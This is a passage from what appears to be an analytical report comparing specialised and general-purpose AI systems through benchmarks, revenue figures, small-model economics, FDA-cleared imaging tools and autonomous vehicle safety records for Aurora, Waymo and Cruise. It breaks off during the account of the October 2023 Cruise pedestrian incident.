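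Tests of broader financial work have since concentrated on general models. In April 2025 the testing company Vals AI introduced a benchmark based on a junior analyst's work, including research in company filings. No model initially scored as high as 50 percent, but by September Anthropic was reporting a score of 55 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general model.

### Law

Legal products usually combine a general-purpose model with a database of cases and statutes. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the database stops the model from inventing law. Products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 percent of questions, compared with 43 percent for GPT-4, which had to answer without looking anything up.

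The advantage was smaller when the general chatbot could search the web. In October 2025 Vals AI compared three legal research products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT using web search. All four scored about 80 percent for accuracy, but the legal products led by about six points on citing suitable authorities, which lawyers have to do in court. The test didn't include products from the largest legal publishers.

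Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, worked with OpenAI to train a custom model on American case law, and said in 2024 that lawyers preferred the model's answers to GPT-4's 97 percent of the time. In May 2025 Harvey reported that seven general models now beat its original system on its own legal benchmark. It began offering models from Anthropic and Google alongside OpenAI's. The custom model's advantage had lasted about a year, but Harvey could keep its customers because its product was designed so that the underlying models could be replaced.

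### Coding

OpenAI's Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on computer code, powered the first popular programming assistants in 2021. OpenAI withdrew Codex from general sale in 2023 and directed developers to its newer general models.

Since 2025, however, companies that sell coding tools have returned to training their own models. They typically start with an open model that can already program and give it realistic tasks inside their own software, where it can search files, edit code and run tests. The training then reinforces the sequences of actions that led to working code. This teaches the model to use one particular product well, which developers of general models have less reason to do.

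Two companies published results that a buyer can compare with general models:

- Cognition released SWE-1.5 in October 2025, using an open model as its base. It scored about 40 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of difficult software tasks, compared with nearly 44 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cognition said it produced text about 13 times as fast.
- Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026 and confirmed, after users had noticed, that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open general model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Composer 2 scored about 62 percent on a test of command-line work, between Claude Opus 4.6 at 58 percent and GPT-5.4 at 75 percent.

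Neither specialised model was the most capable available. Both companies offered nearly the same ability faster or at a lower price, which can be worthwhile for a programmer who waits for the model dozens of times a day. They also had a reason unrelated to quality for offering their own models, since their main suppliers, Anthropic and OpenAI, sell competing coding tools.

Developers of general models also release specialised ones, though often only briefly. OpenAI released several Codex versions of GPT-5 for programming, then built the coding ability of GPT-5.3-Codex into its general model, GPT-5.4. Cursor's model is specialised, but it depends on a general model that someone else paid to train. These cases fit neither the view that specialised models keep a lasting advantage nor the view that they disappear.

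### Mathematics

Mathematics should suit specialised systems, because a computer can check a formal proof. In January 2024 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaGeometry, which combined a small language model with a program that works out the consequences of geometric facts. When the program could not complete a proof, the language model added a point or line to the diagram. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, while GPT-4 solved none.

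AlphaProof handled other kinds of mathematics by writing proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. It learned by attempting millions of problems and reinforcing the proofs that passed. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, whereas human contestants get nine hours in total.

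General reasoning models overtook them a year later. In 2025, an experimental model from OpenAI and a version of Google's Gemini each solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points. Both read the problems in ordinary language and worked within the contestants' time limits. Google's model was partly specialised, because Google had given it extra training on mathematical reasoning and some advice about olympiad problems. But models in the same family could also write emails and explain tax forms, which AlphaProof could not.

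Specialised provers also kept improving. Harmonic, an American start-up, also solved five of the 2025 problems, with proofs that a computer had checked in Lean. For a customer who needs certainty, such as a company verifying a chip design, a checked proof is worth more than a convincing argument in English. General models have since learned to write Lean proofs too, and have moved from competition problems to research mathematics. The checker is still useful, but customers no longer need a specialised model to write the proofs.

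### From test scores to buying decisions

Benchmarks compare answers, but a hospital choosing a product also has to consider privacy rules, its existing record system, the contract, who is liable for a mistake, and price, which few of these tests include. A refusal counts against UpToDate's product in a test, yet a cautious hospital might prefer a product that declines to answer when its sources offer little evidence.

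Tests also often cover the wrong tasks. Most published evaluations cover diagnosis or exam questions, but *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of a study in the medical journal *JAMA*, reports that 33.1 percent of 271 million questions to the OpenEvidence service concerned treatment and only 13.9 percent concerned diagnosis. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the study didn't measure whether the answers were right. None of the tests described here measured whether patients did better.

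Some users rely on both kinds of system. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a research and education centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. A ranking with a single winner would not reflect this. A hospital might sensibly use both, particularly if one is free to its doctors.

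Scores also go out of date quickly. The *Nature Medicine* study appeared on 12 June 2026 with results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, when Feng and colleagues were about to test GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. By November, Zhao and colleagues had reported results for a version of GPT-5.6. OpenEvidence released three new models in September, and another of its models, Darwin, scored 100 percent on MedQA, according to *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026). The OpenEvidence product in the June study had scored 89.6 percent.

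OpenEvidence's perfect score on MedQA is less useful to a buyer than it sounds. In 2024, physicians reviewing the test for Google researchers found that about 7 percent of its questions had missing information, a wrong official answer or more than one defensible answer. Unless OpenEvidence used a corrected version, its model must have given some of the same wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues found that all ten systems they tested got at least 97 percent of multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines right, but none earned half the available points on the real laboratory reports.

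A buyer who signs a three-year contract will use several generations of models that nobody has tested yet. The supplier's record of adopting better models may matter more than the current model's score on the day of purchase. A hospital can keep a few hundred of its own past questions, with answers its specialists have agreed on, and use them to test the new model whenever a supplier changes it.

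## Market records: what businesses and consumers buy

Records of what customers pay for and use measure commercial success more directly than any benchmark does. In 2026, most recorded spending went to companies that sell general-purpose models, though some of it came through products built for one kind of work.

### Revenue of the general providers

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The figures come from a filing with the US securities regulator, so they are more reliable than most in this industry. Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic, üçüncü çeyrekte yaklaşık 17 milyar dolar gelir elde etti* (2026) gives $33.24 billion for the first nine months, which leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter.

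OpenAI's accounts are private, but press reports cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's expectations. Annualised revenue usually means revenue from a recent period scaled up to a year, but *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes OpenAI's version as income from active subscriptions plus a projection of how much customers will use its products. A quarter of $50 billion is $12.5 billion, which is less than Anthropic's quarterly revenue, but OpenAI's figure is a projection, while Anthropic has already earned its revenue.

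Neither company is clearly ahead on profit. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, according to Landymore. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Without a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, so general providers are competing on price even as demand rises sharply.

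Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, notes from the same filing that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are six months old or less. That should worry anyone planning a specialised model, because one that takes a year to build and two more to earn back its cost may face half a dozen generations of general models in that time.

Some of this revenue comes from a product built for one kind of work. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, the biggest driver of the company's growth. Claude Code's annualised revenue passed $2.5 billion in February 2026, about 18 percent of the $14 billion total that Anthropic reported then. The product has since broadened. According to the market-research firm Sacra, add-ons extend it to documentation, analysis and creating files, which fits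 the hypothesis that limits are a first step.

### Personal agents

OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, personal agents launched in 2026, are the most general AI products on sale to consumers. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) reports that they can access a user's emails, logins and calendar, and that some can read phone notifications.

More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Setting up an account takes much less commitment than using it. A few weeks after the launch, just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week and just over 4 million used it in some way, according to internal Meta figures in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. That is quick adoption for a new kind of product, but it doesn't show what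 anyone would pay. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, forecasts that Muse will bring in more revenue per user than the company's apps, according to Bell's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (2026).

OpenAI hasn't published a comparable figure for Dots, which it opened on 2 December to subscribers paying $20 a month. Even a large number would be hard to interpret, because the same subscription includes ChatGPT. Two or three months of sign-ups also can't show whether general agents are taking work from narrow products. That would require evidence that people are cancelling a travel app or an email organiser because their agent does the job.

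### Specialised products

Revenue figures for specialised products are older and patchier. These four come from the companies or from press reports, and all are annualised:

| Product | Work | Annualised revenue | Models underneath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | Law | About $190 million, end of 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
| OpenEvidence | Clinicians' questions | More than $100 million, January 2026 | Not disclosed |
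| Cursor | Programming | About $2 billion, February 2026 | Several general models, and its own built on Kimi K2.5 |
| Claude Code | Programming | More than $2.5 billion, February 2026 | Anthropic's own |

Harvey, OpenEvidence and Cursor together were earning about $570 million a quarter around the start of 2026. Anthropic took in about eight times as much in the first quarter. Specialised products bring in far more in programming than in law or medicine, even though general chatbots are strongest there. So a lack of good general alternatives can't be the main reason people buy specialised products.

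Harvey is better evidence that a narrow product can sell for more than a general one. The company said in March 2026 that more than 100,000 lawyers used its product, and its revenue works out to roughly $1,900 per lawyer per year. A business subscription to a general chatbot cost about $300 to $360 per year. Law firms were paying five or six times as much for a product that ran on the same models, presumably for its legal sources, document handling and confidentiality terms. The comparison is rough because the revenue figure is a few months older than the user count, but the gap is too large to be explained by that difference in dates.

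OpenEvidence is free for American clinicians and earns its money from advertising. Its popularity shows that doctors find it useful, but its revenue depends on how much drug companies will pay to reach them. A rival that charged hospitals for the same answers might earn much less.

### One sale, two winners

Most makers of these products pay a general provider for each use, so one sale can count as revenue for both narrow and general AI, as with the hospital's clinical assistant earlier. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for legal software. The software's maker spends $30 of that to rent a general model through a cloud company, which passes $24 to the model's developer. (Sacra lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the companies through which developers can rent Claude.) If all three sellers report everything they receive as revenue, AI sales appear to total $154, though the law firm spent only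 $100.

The specialised product's company keeps $70, the cloud company keeps $6 and the general model's developer keeps $24. By that measure, the specialised product did best. But the model's developer may collect a similar share from thousands of products in other fields, and so become much larger than any of the companies that sell them.

Surveys of buyers don't require adding up suppliers' revenue, but they have other problems. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, asked 495 American business decision-makers about their spending in November 2025 and found Anthropic well ahead of its rivals. *Anthropic IPO Preview* rightly calls this a survey by an interested party. A manager who buys a medical dictation product cannot know how much of the fee goes to a model developer. The survey also leaves out consumers, companies outside the United States and systems that firms build for themselves.

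Menlo has also published one of the few estimates that split spending by type of product. It estimated that companies spent about $19 billion on generative AI applications in 2025, including $3.5 billion on products for a single industry, $7.3 billion on products for a single department (mostly programming tools) and $8.4 billion on general assistants. If those numbers are roughly right, specialised products took more than half of application spending, although most of them ran on general-purpose models.

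### The case for small models

A buyer can also replace the general model with a smaller one. The fullest argument for doing so is *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers mostly at the chip maker Nvidia. It defines a small model as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one person's agent. In 2025 that included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

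An AI agent that books travel might call a language model once to read a request, again to fill in a search form, and a third time to summarise the results. Belcak and colleagues argue that most such calls are repetitive and that the agent's instructions already confine a broad model to a tiny part of its abilities, so a small model fine-tuned for that part would be enough. The small model might even be more reliable, because other software has to read the output, and a model trained on a single format is less likely to switch to another.

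They support this with test results. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models on common-sense reasoning and writing code while running about 15 times as fast. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B beat GPT-4o at calling software tools. A model with 70 billion to 175 billion parameters also takes 10 to 30 times as much time, energy and computation to serve as one with 7 billion. Most of that gap comes from the difference in size, because a conventional model uses every parameter for each token (word fragment) it processes.

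Their procedure for switching an existing agent runs roughly as follows:

1. Record the agent's calls to its large model, along with the replies.
2. Remove private data and unsuccessful runs.
3. Sort the calls into recurring tasks.
4. Choose a small model for each task and fine-tune it on the recorded replies.
5. Send those calls to the small models, keep the large one for everything else, and repeat as new records come in.

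One estimate for three open-source agents is that small models could handle between 40 and 70 percent of the calls. If all calls cost the same and 60 percent of them move to a model that costs a twentieth as much, the total bill falls by 57 percent. That is a good saving, but far less than the tenfold or thirtyfold reduction in the headline estimate, because the calls that stay with the large model make up nearly all of the remaining cost.

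The estimate is also dated, because many newer large models use only some of their parameters at a time. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion parameters but uses around 5 billion for each token, fewer than a conventional 7-billion-parameter model. Comparing total sizes now exaggerates the difference in running cost, although gpt-oss-120b still needs much more memory than the smaller model.

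Small models waste a lot of energy on ordinary hardware, too. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured a model with 1.7 billion parameters on Nvidia's B300. The chip used 1,120 times as much energy per token as the arithmetic required when serving one user, and 391 times as much when serving sixteen. Part of the excess came from a fixed delay of more than a millisecond per token, however small the model. A company with few users would therefore save less by using a smaller model than the difference in size suggests. Manohararajah and Thangarasa have an interest in this finding because they are designing a chip to remove the waste. Nobody has manufactured their chip yet.

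Mistakes may matter more than either point. Suppose a call to the large model costs 1 cent, a call to the small one costs 0.05 cents, and each failure takes $1 of somebody's time to fix. The small model saves 0.95 cents a call, but one extra failure in every 105 calls would wipe out that saving. Belcak and colleagues acknowledge the objection that large models understand language better than small ones of the same generation. Fine-tuning can close that gap on a fixed job like sorting financial news, as it did for FinGPT, but a company would have to measure the remaining failures on its own tasks.

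Small specialists also help large models. Manohararajah and Thangarasa describe small models that screen requests for safety, choose an agent's next tool, or draft the next few tokens for a large model to check in a single pass. In their simulations, drafting made large open models up to 6.6 times as fast for a single user. A customer paying for the large model wouldn't know the small one was there, and no sales record would list it separately.

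### What usage records show

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), the best-known public study of usage, provides little evidence in favour of small models. It analysed more than 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models. The researchers work at OpenRouter and at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter, so they have a commercial reason to describe a market in which customers need many models.

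Among models that anyone can download, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share to larger ones, even as developers kept releasing new small models. The study's figures for individual models show how little a low price achieved by itself. The prices are what users actually paid per million tokens, after discounts for repeated text:

| Model | Price per million tokens | Usage, compared with Qwen 2 7B |
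|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $1.96 | About 9,000 times |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.15 | About 5,900 times |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) | $0.39 | About 4,400 times |
| GPT-5 Pro | $34.97 | About 3 times |
| Granite 4.0 Micro | $0.04 | About the same |
| Qwen 2 7B | $0.05 | 1 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost almost 38 times as much as Qwen 2 7B and handled about 9,000 times as many tokens, though the comparison is a little unfair because Qwen 2 7B was old by then. Gemini 2.0 Flash is harder for Belcak and colleagues to explain. Google sells it as a general model, and its price was so low that a specialist had little room to undercut it.

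Across all models, a 10 percent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. Expensive models are usually better, so this comparison can't really establish Aubakirova and colleagues' conclusion that demand is fairly insensitive to price. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues estimated short-run price elasticities just above one, using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. At that level, a 10 percent price cut increases use by slightly more than 10 percent, so total spending barely changes.

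They also found that open models were 90 percent cheaper than closed ones of the same measured intelligence. Yet open models' share of tokens stayed below 30 percent, according to a passage from the study quoted in whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. Buyers of closed models paid roughly ten times as much for qualities the intelligence scores didn't measure, perhaps reliability, speed or a supplier they trusted. Specialised products also sell qualities that benchmarks leave out, so this pattern favours them over products whose only advantage is a cheaper model.

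The premium may be shrinking. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* reports that Chinese open models have since risen to more than half of OpenRouter's usage. But open models aren't necessarily small or specialised. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, a popular one, has about a trillion parameters and is as general as the American models it competes with.

Belcak and colleagues expect agents to mix models and use small ones by default. An earlier study, *Demand for LLMs* (2025), found that many applications on OpenRouter used several models at once. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model had grown, but most firms still concentrated their use on a single model. They read this pattern as a sign that firms were experimenting. The pattern doesn't fit well with agents that send each task to its own specialist model.

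Neither study covers most of the market. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) reports that OpenRouter handles just under 1 percent of it. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* (Mozilla.ai) notes that small models often run on people's own laptops and servers, where no online service can count them. Mozilla.ai offers a tool for tracking that use, which gives it a reason to raise this objection, but the objection is correct, and Aubakirova and colleagues make it too. A company that followed the five steps above would probably run its fine-tuned models privately. OpenRouter's records are therefore evidence against small models sold as an online service, but provide almost no evidence about private ones.

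### What falling prices do to a specialist

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If a specialised model is r times cheaper than a general one of the same ability, and its own price stays put, the advantage lasts:

months = 12 · ln(r) / ln(13)

If a general model's price falls 13-fold a year, a narrow system's tenfold price advantage disappears in about 11 months, and a thirtyfold one in about 16. In the earlier email example, leaving out handovers, the narrow system cost 0.1 cents an email against the general model's 2 cents, and it recovered its extra building cost after about 25 million emails. After one year of that decline, the general model would cost about 0.15 cents an email, and recovering the whole building cost at the new prices would take about 890 million emails. After a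 second year, the general model would be cheaper.

Epoch's figure is an average, and individual cases vary widely. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop. At the average rate, it would have fallen about 47-fold.

The same trend also helps small models. A given score gets cheaper partly because smaller models can reach it, so the range of work small models can do grows every year. Last year's specialist model loses value, along with the money spent training it, but its maker can fine-tune the newest small model to replace it. For a simple job like answering refund questions, the buyer can choose the cheapest model that answers them correctly.

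Companies have used falling prices mainly to move to more capable models rather than to save money, according to a 2026 version of the Demirer study quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. The median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. If buyers keep upgrading, they will keep dropping small models, even ones that would have met their needs a year earlier.

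Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that token prices fell about 600-fold from 2020 to 2026, or less than threefold a year. That is much slower than Epoch's rate because the price per token doesn't reflect improvements in the models. The best models have stayed expensive. OpenAI charged $60 for a million output tokens when GPT-4 came out in 2023, and Anthropic's price for Claude Fable 5.1 was $50, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A specialist that matches the best general model on one valuable task can still undercut it by a wide margin, but only for about as long as it takes the next cheap general model to catch up.

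### Medical imaging, where the law asks for a stated use

Radiology departments buy narrow software partly because regulators approve it for specific uses. In the United States, the maker of an AI tool tells the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) what the tool is for, such as flagging CT scans with suspected brain bleeds so that a radiologist looks at those scans sooner. The maker usually also shows that the tool is as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market. Adding a substantially different use generally requires another clearance.

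The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had passed 1,300 entries by the end of 2025, about three-quarters of them in radiology. This count is weak evidence of narrow AI's commercial success because it mostly reflects the FDA's rules. One piece of software with ten uses may need several entries, and a new version of an old product may need another. The list also doesn't include sales figures, and some of the devices may have hardly any users.

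Insurance records suggest that few medical AI devices earned much in the early years. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, searched claims from 2018 to the middle of 2023 and found only 16 AI procedures with their own billing codes. Two accounted for most of the use, with 67,306 claims for assessing coronary artery disease and 15,097 for detecting eye damage from diabetes. Hospitals buy much of their imaging software by subscription from their own budgets, so claims miss those sales and show only where somebody outside the hospital agreed to pay.

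HeartFlow, which makes the leading coronary product, had revenue of about $126 million in 2024. Its software builds a model of the patient's arteries from a CT scan and calculates how well blood flows through them. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, pays hospitals about $1,000 for each analysis, partly because it can spare a patient an invasive test. A tool that only moves urgent scans up the queue doesn't replace a test, so its maker has to persuade each hospital that faster treatment is worth the subscription.

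Developers have started to build these approved uses on broader models. In early 2025 Aidoc, an Israeli company, received clearance for a tool that flags rib fractures and runs on a foundation model it had trained on medical images. A year later the FDA cleared an Aidoc product that checks abdominal CT scans for 14 urgent conditions. Each condition still needed its own evidence, so the permission stayed narrow even though the underlying model had become more general. If training the model to detect a new condition costs little, most of the expense of adding one will come from gathering evidence and obtaining clearance, and a company with a single-purpose model has no advantage in either.

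A hospital that buys the 14-condition product still has to pay a radiologist to read the whole scan, because the patient may have a condition the product doesn't check for.

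## Safety records: whether a limited domain makes AI safer

Regulators ask the makers of medical software to state its intended use, partly to have something definite to test. Most claims that narrow AI is safer rely on the same reasoning. This reasoning is good, but it applies much better to a self-driving truck that stays off city streets than to a chatbot instructed to discuss only refunds.

### How a limit helps

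Limiting an AI system's domain reduces the number of situations its developer has to test. A truck that drives on one kind of road, in daylight and dry weather, has one combination of conditions to cover. A truck that drives on three kinds of road, by day and night, in four kinds of weather has 24 combinations, and each has its own rare hazards.

A limited domain can also make it easier for a system to fail safely. Mine trucks and yard trucks stop when they can't identify something. On a highway, stopping in a lane of traffic can cause a crash, so a truck with a fault has to keep driving until it reaches the shoulder. Yards are small and slow, but Outrider's safety system for yard trucks still uses 14 mechanisms to address more than 200,000 hazards, and it can override the driving software and halt the truck, according to FreightWaves' *Outrider builds industry-first safety system for driverless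 yard operations*. TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification organisation, found that Outrider's approach met its requirements, but it reviewed the system's design, not years of driverless operation.

None of this helps if the system doesn't detect that it has left its domain. Weather can take a taxi outside its domain even on streets the company chose. Waymo suspended its Atlanta service after its cars had trouble with floods, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The flooded streets were still inside the mapped boundary.

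Finally, a developer can finish a safety case for a limited system. The developer of a self-driving truck can list what it may encounter between Dallas and Houston, even if the list is long, whereas nobody can list everything that users will ask a personal agent to do.

### The parts of a truck's safety case

Aurora has published the outline of its safety case. At the top is the claim that its self-driving vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Aurora (2023) divides this into five parts, and slides from Aurora (2024) give the number of claims in each:

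| Part | What Aurora has to show | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient | The truck is safe in normal operation | 239 |
| Fail-safe | It is safe when something on it breaks | 45 |
| Continuously improving | Aurora finds safety problems and corrects them | 57 |
| Resilient | The truck is safe despite foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events | 79 |
| Trustworthy | The company itself deserves trust | 40 |

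About half of the 460 claims concern ordinary driving, and many of the others concern Aurora itself. One of these is that the company measures safety indicators and uses them to monitor safety. Aurora says the evidence for a claim can include test results, audits and peer reviews.

To support a claim that the truck will stop for a car stalled in its lane, Aurora would need evidence that the sensors can detect the car in time, that the software recognises that it isn't moving, and that the brakes can stop a loaded trailer. Aurora says its newest lidar has a range of one kilometre, which gives the truck about 34 seconds at highway speed. The truck in the earlier example needed 226 metres to stop on a wet road, so the lidar's range is good evidence for the first point, but it isn't evidence for the other two.

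For each new product, Aurora works out which safety claims apply and gathers evidence for them. A highway truck needs a lot of evidence about stalled cars and very little about school crossings, so limiting the truck to highways saves work. For its first driverless launch, Aurora needed a completed safety case only for the route between Dallas and Houston. By early 2026 Aurora considered its software "sufficiently generalized" to begin expanding across the Sun Belt, but it still needs evidence that the software drives safely in new places.

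The main weakness of a safety case is that the company usually writes it and decides when it is complete, though Torc hires an outside assessor to review its arguments and evidence. The term "acceptably safe" also doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, and Aurora says that some risk will always remain. Aurora released a 75-page safety report before its launch, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora unveils safety blueprint ahead of driverless truck debut*, but that is too short to include the evidence for hundreds of claims. Outsiders therefore have to rely mainly on the crash record.

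### How many miles are enough

If a truck has r serious crashes per mile on average, and crashes are independent, the chance of driving N miles without one is:

P(no crashes) = e^(−rN)

The upper limit on r with 95 percent confidence is the rate that would produce a clean record only 5 percent of the time. Setting e^(−rN) to 0.05 gives rN = ln(20), or about 3, so the limit is about 3/N, which is the earlier rule of thumb.

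For Aurora's 440,000 driverless miles up to June 2026, the limit is about 680 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. In 2023, about 5,400 large trucks in the United States were involved in fatal crashes over roughly 330 billion miles, or 1.6 per 100 million miles. Aurora's clean record therefore rules out only a fatal crash rate more than 400 times that of ordinary trucks, which few people would have expected even without the record.

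To show a rate below 1.6, Aurora would need about 190 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 150,000 miles a year, would take more than six years to drive that far. One fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 300 million miles, and two would raise it to about 390 million, even if other drivers caused both.

Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND paper, *Driving to Safety*, contains the standard calculation of how far self-driving cars must travel to demonstrate their safety. Road deaths in the United States were running at 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded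 that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before putting the vehicles into service.

Limiting the domain doesn't reduce these mileages, and it can increase them. Human drivers have fewer fatal crashes per mile on freeways than on surface streets, so a highway truck has to match a lower rate, which takes more miles to demonstrate. But miles on a single route are all evidence about the same conditions. When a company adds a new kind of road or weather, or changes the truck as Aurora did in July, it starts with few relevant miles.

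Less serious crashes are common enough to measure sooner, but Aurora reports them in a way that is hard to interpret. Its figure of "zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions" leaves out any collisions it attributes to other causes. Even a record with no collisions at all would prove little so far. Human drivers on city streets have about four police-reported crashes per million miles, and at that rate about one driver in six would cover 440,000 miles without any.

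Waymo's crash rate depends heavily on whether it includes all crashes or only those attributed to Waymo's cars. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, and judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main cause of only 10. Counting only those 10 would make Waymo look more than six times as safe, but the human rates include every crash, whoever caused it.

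### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's taxis have driven enough miles for a useful comparison of injury crashes. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, by Waymo's own researchers, is Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took human crash records for 2023 from the counties that include Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.
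2. They combined these with traffic data to calculate crash rates for each place, time of day and part of the week.
3. They weighted the rates to match where and when Waymo's cars drove.
4. They compared the result with Waymo's crashes over 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, using reports that operators must file with the federal regulator.

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95 percent confidence interval |
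|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 77% to 88% |
| Airbag deployment | 86% | 80% to 93% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% | 78% to 100% |

The weighting matters because crash rates are much higher overnight, and Waymo does four times as large a share of its driving then as people do. The weighting raised the human crash rates by 41 to 71 percent. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still have been roughly 70 to 75 percent.

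Teoh and colleagues, who don't work for Waymo, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They read reports on 977 incidents involving driverless or supervised vehicles from several companies, discarded the irrelevant ones, and judged which of the rest would have led a reasonable person to call the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. But Waymo's rate was only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and it was 3 percent higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on just two crashes.

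The most common objection is that Waymo supplies much of the data, since it publishes its own mileage and writes its own crash reports. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to read crash reports from all operators. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but the model identified this from the written descriptions in only 7. The descriptions may therefore make the automated vehicle look more passive than it was. That could affect judgements of fault, but an injury or an airbag deployment would be much harder to hide.

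Empty cars also lower the injury rate. About half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang found that 28 percent of the more serious crashes of all driverless vehicles involved an injury, compared with 66 percent for human drivers. Among driverless vehicles with passengers, the figure was 44 percent. Empty cars thus account for about 42 percent of the gap in injury rates, but they can't explain why Waymo has fewer crashes.

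Waymo does not appear to be shifting crashes onto other people by braking so abruptly that they hit its cars. Jang found that driverless vehicles did the hitting in only about one in nine of the more serious rear-end crashes, compared with half for human drivers, which abrupt braking could explain. But Teoh and colleagues estimated that other drivers also rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than they rear-ended human-driven ones, although the estimate is imprecise.

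Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo directly with human drivers, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been involved in about six over the 271.3 million driverless miles Waymo had driven by June 2026.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's taxis crash less often than human drivers on the streets where the taxis operate, but much weaker evidence that their limited domain is the reason. The comparisons use human drivers in the same areas and exclude freeways for both, which removes most of the advantage Waymo gets from avoiding difficult places. A direct test would need Waymo's crash rate outside its domain, but it doesn't drive there.

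The closest substitute for a direct test is to check whether the safety record gets worse as the domain grows. Waymo reported 94 percent fewer serious crashes up to March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and now reports 95 percent fewer up to June. That is encouraging, but both figures cover only surface streets in five established areas and leave out freeways and the cities Waymo has added most recently.

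### Cruise in October 2023

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, operated in San Francisco under the same kind of limits as Waymo. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, then stopped on top of her. Its software misread the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over out of traffic, its usual response to such an impact, and dragged her about 20 feet.

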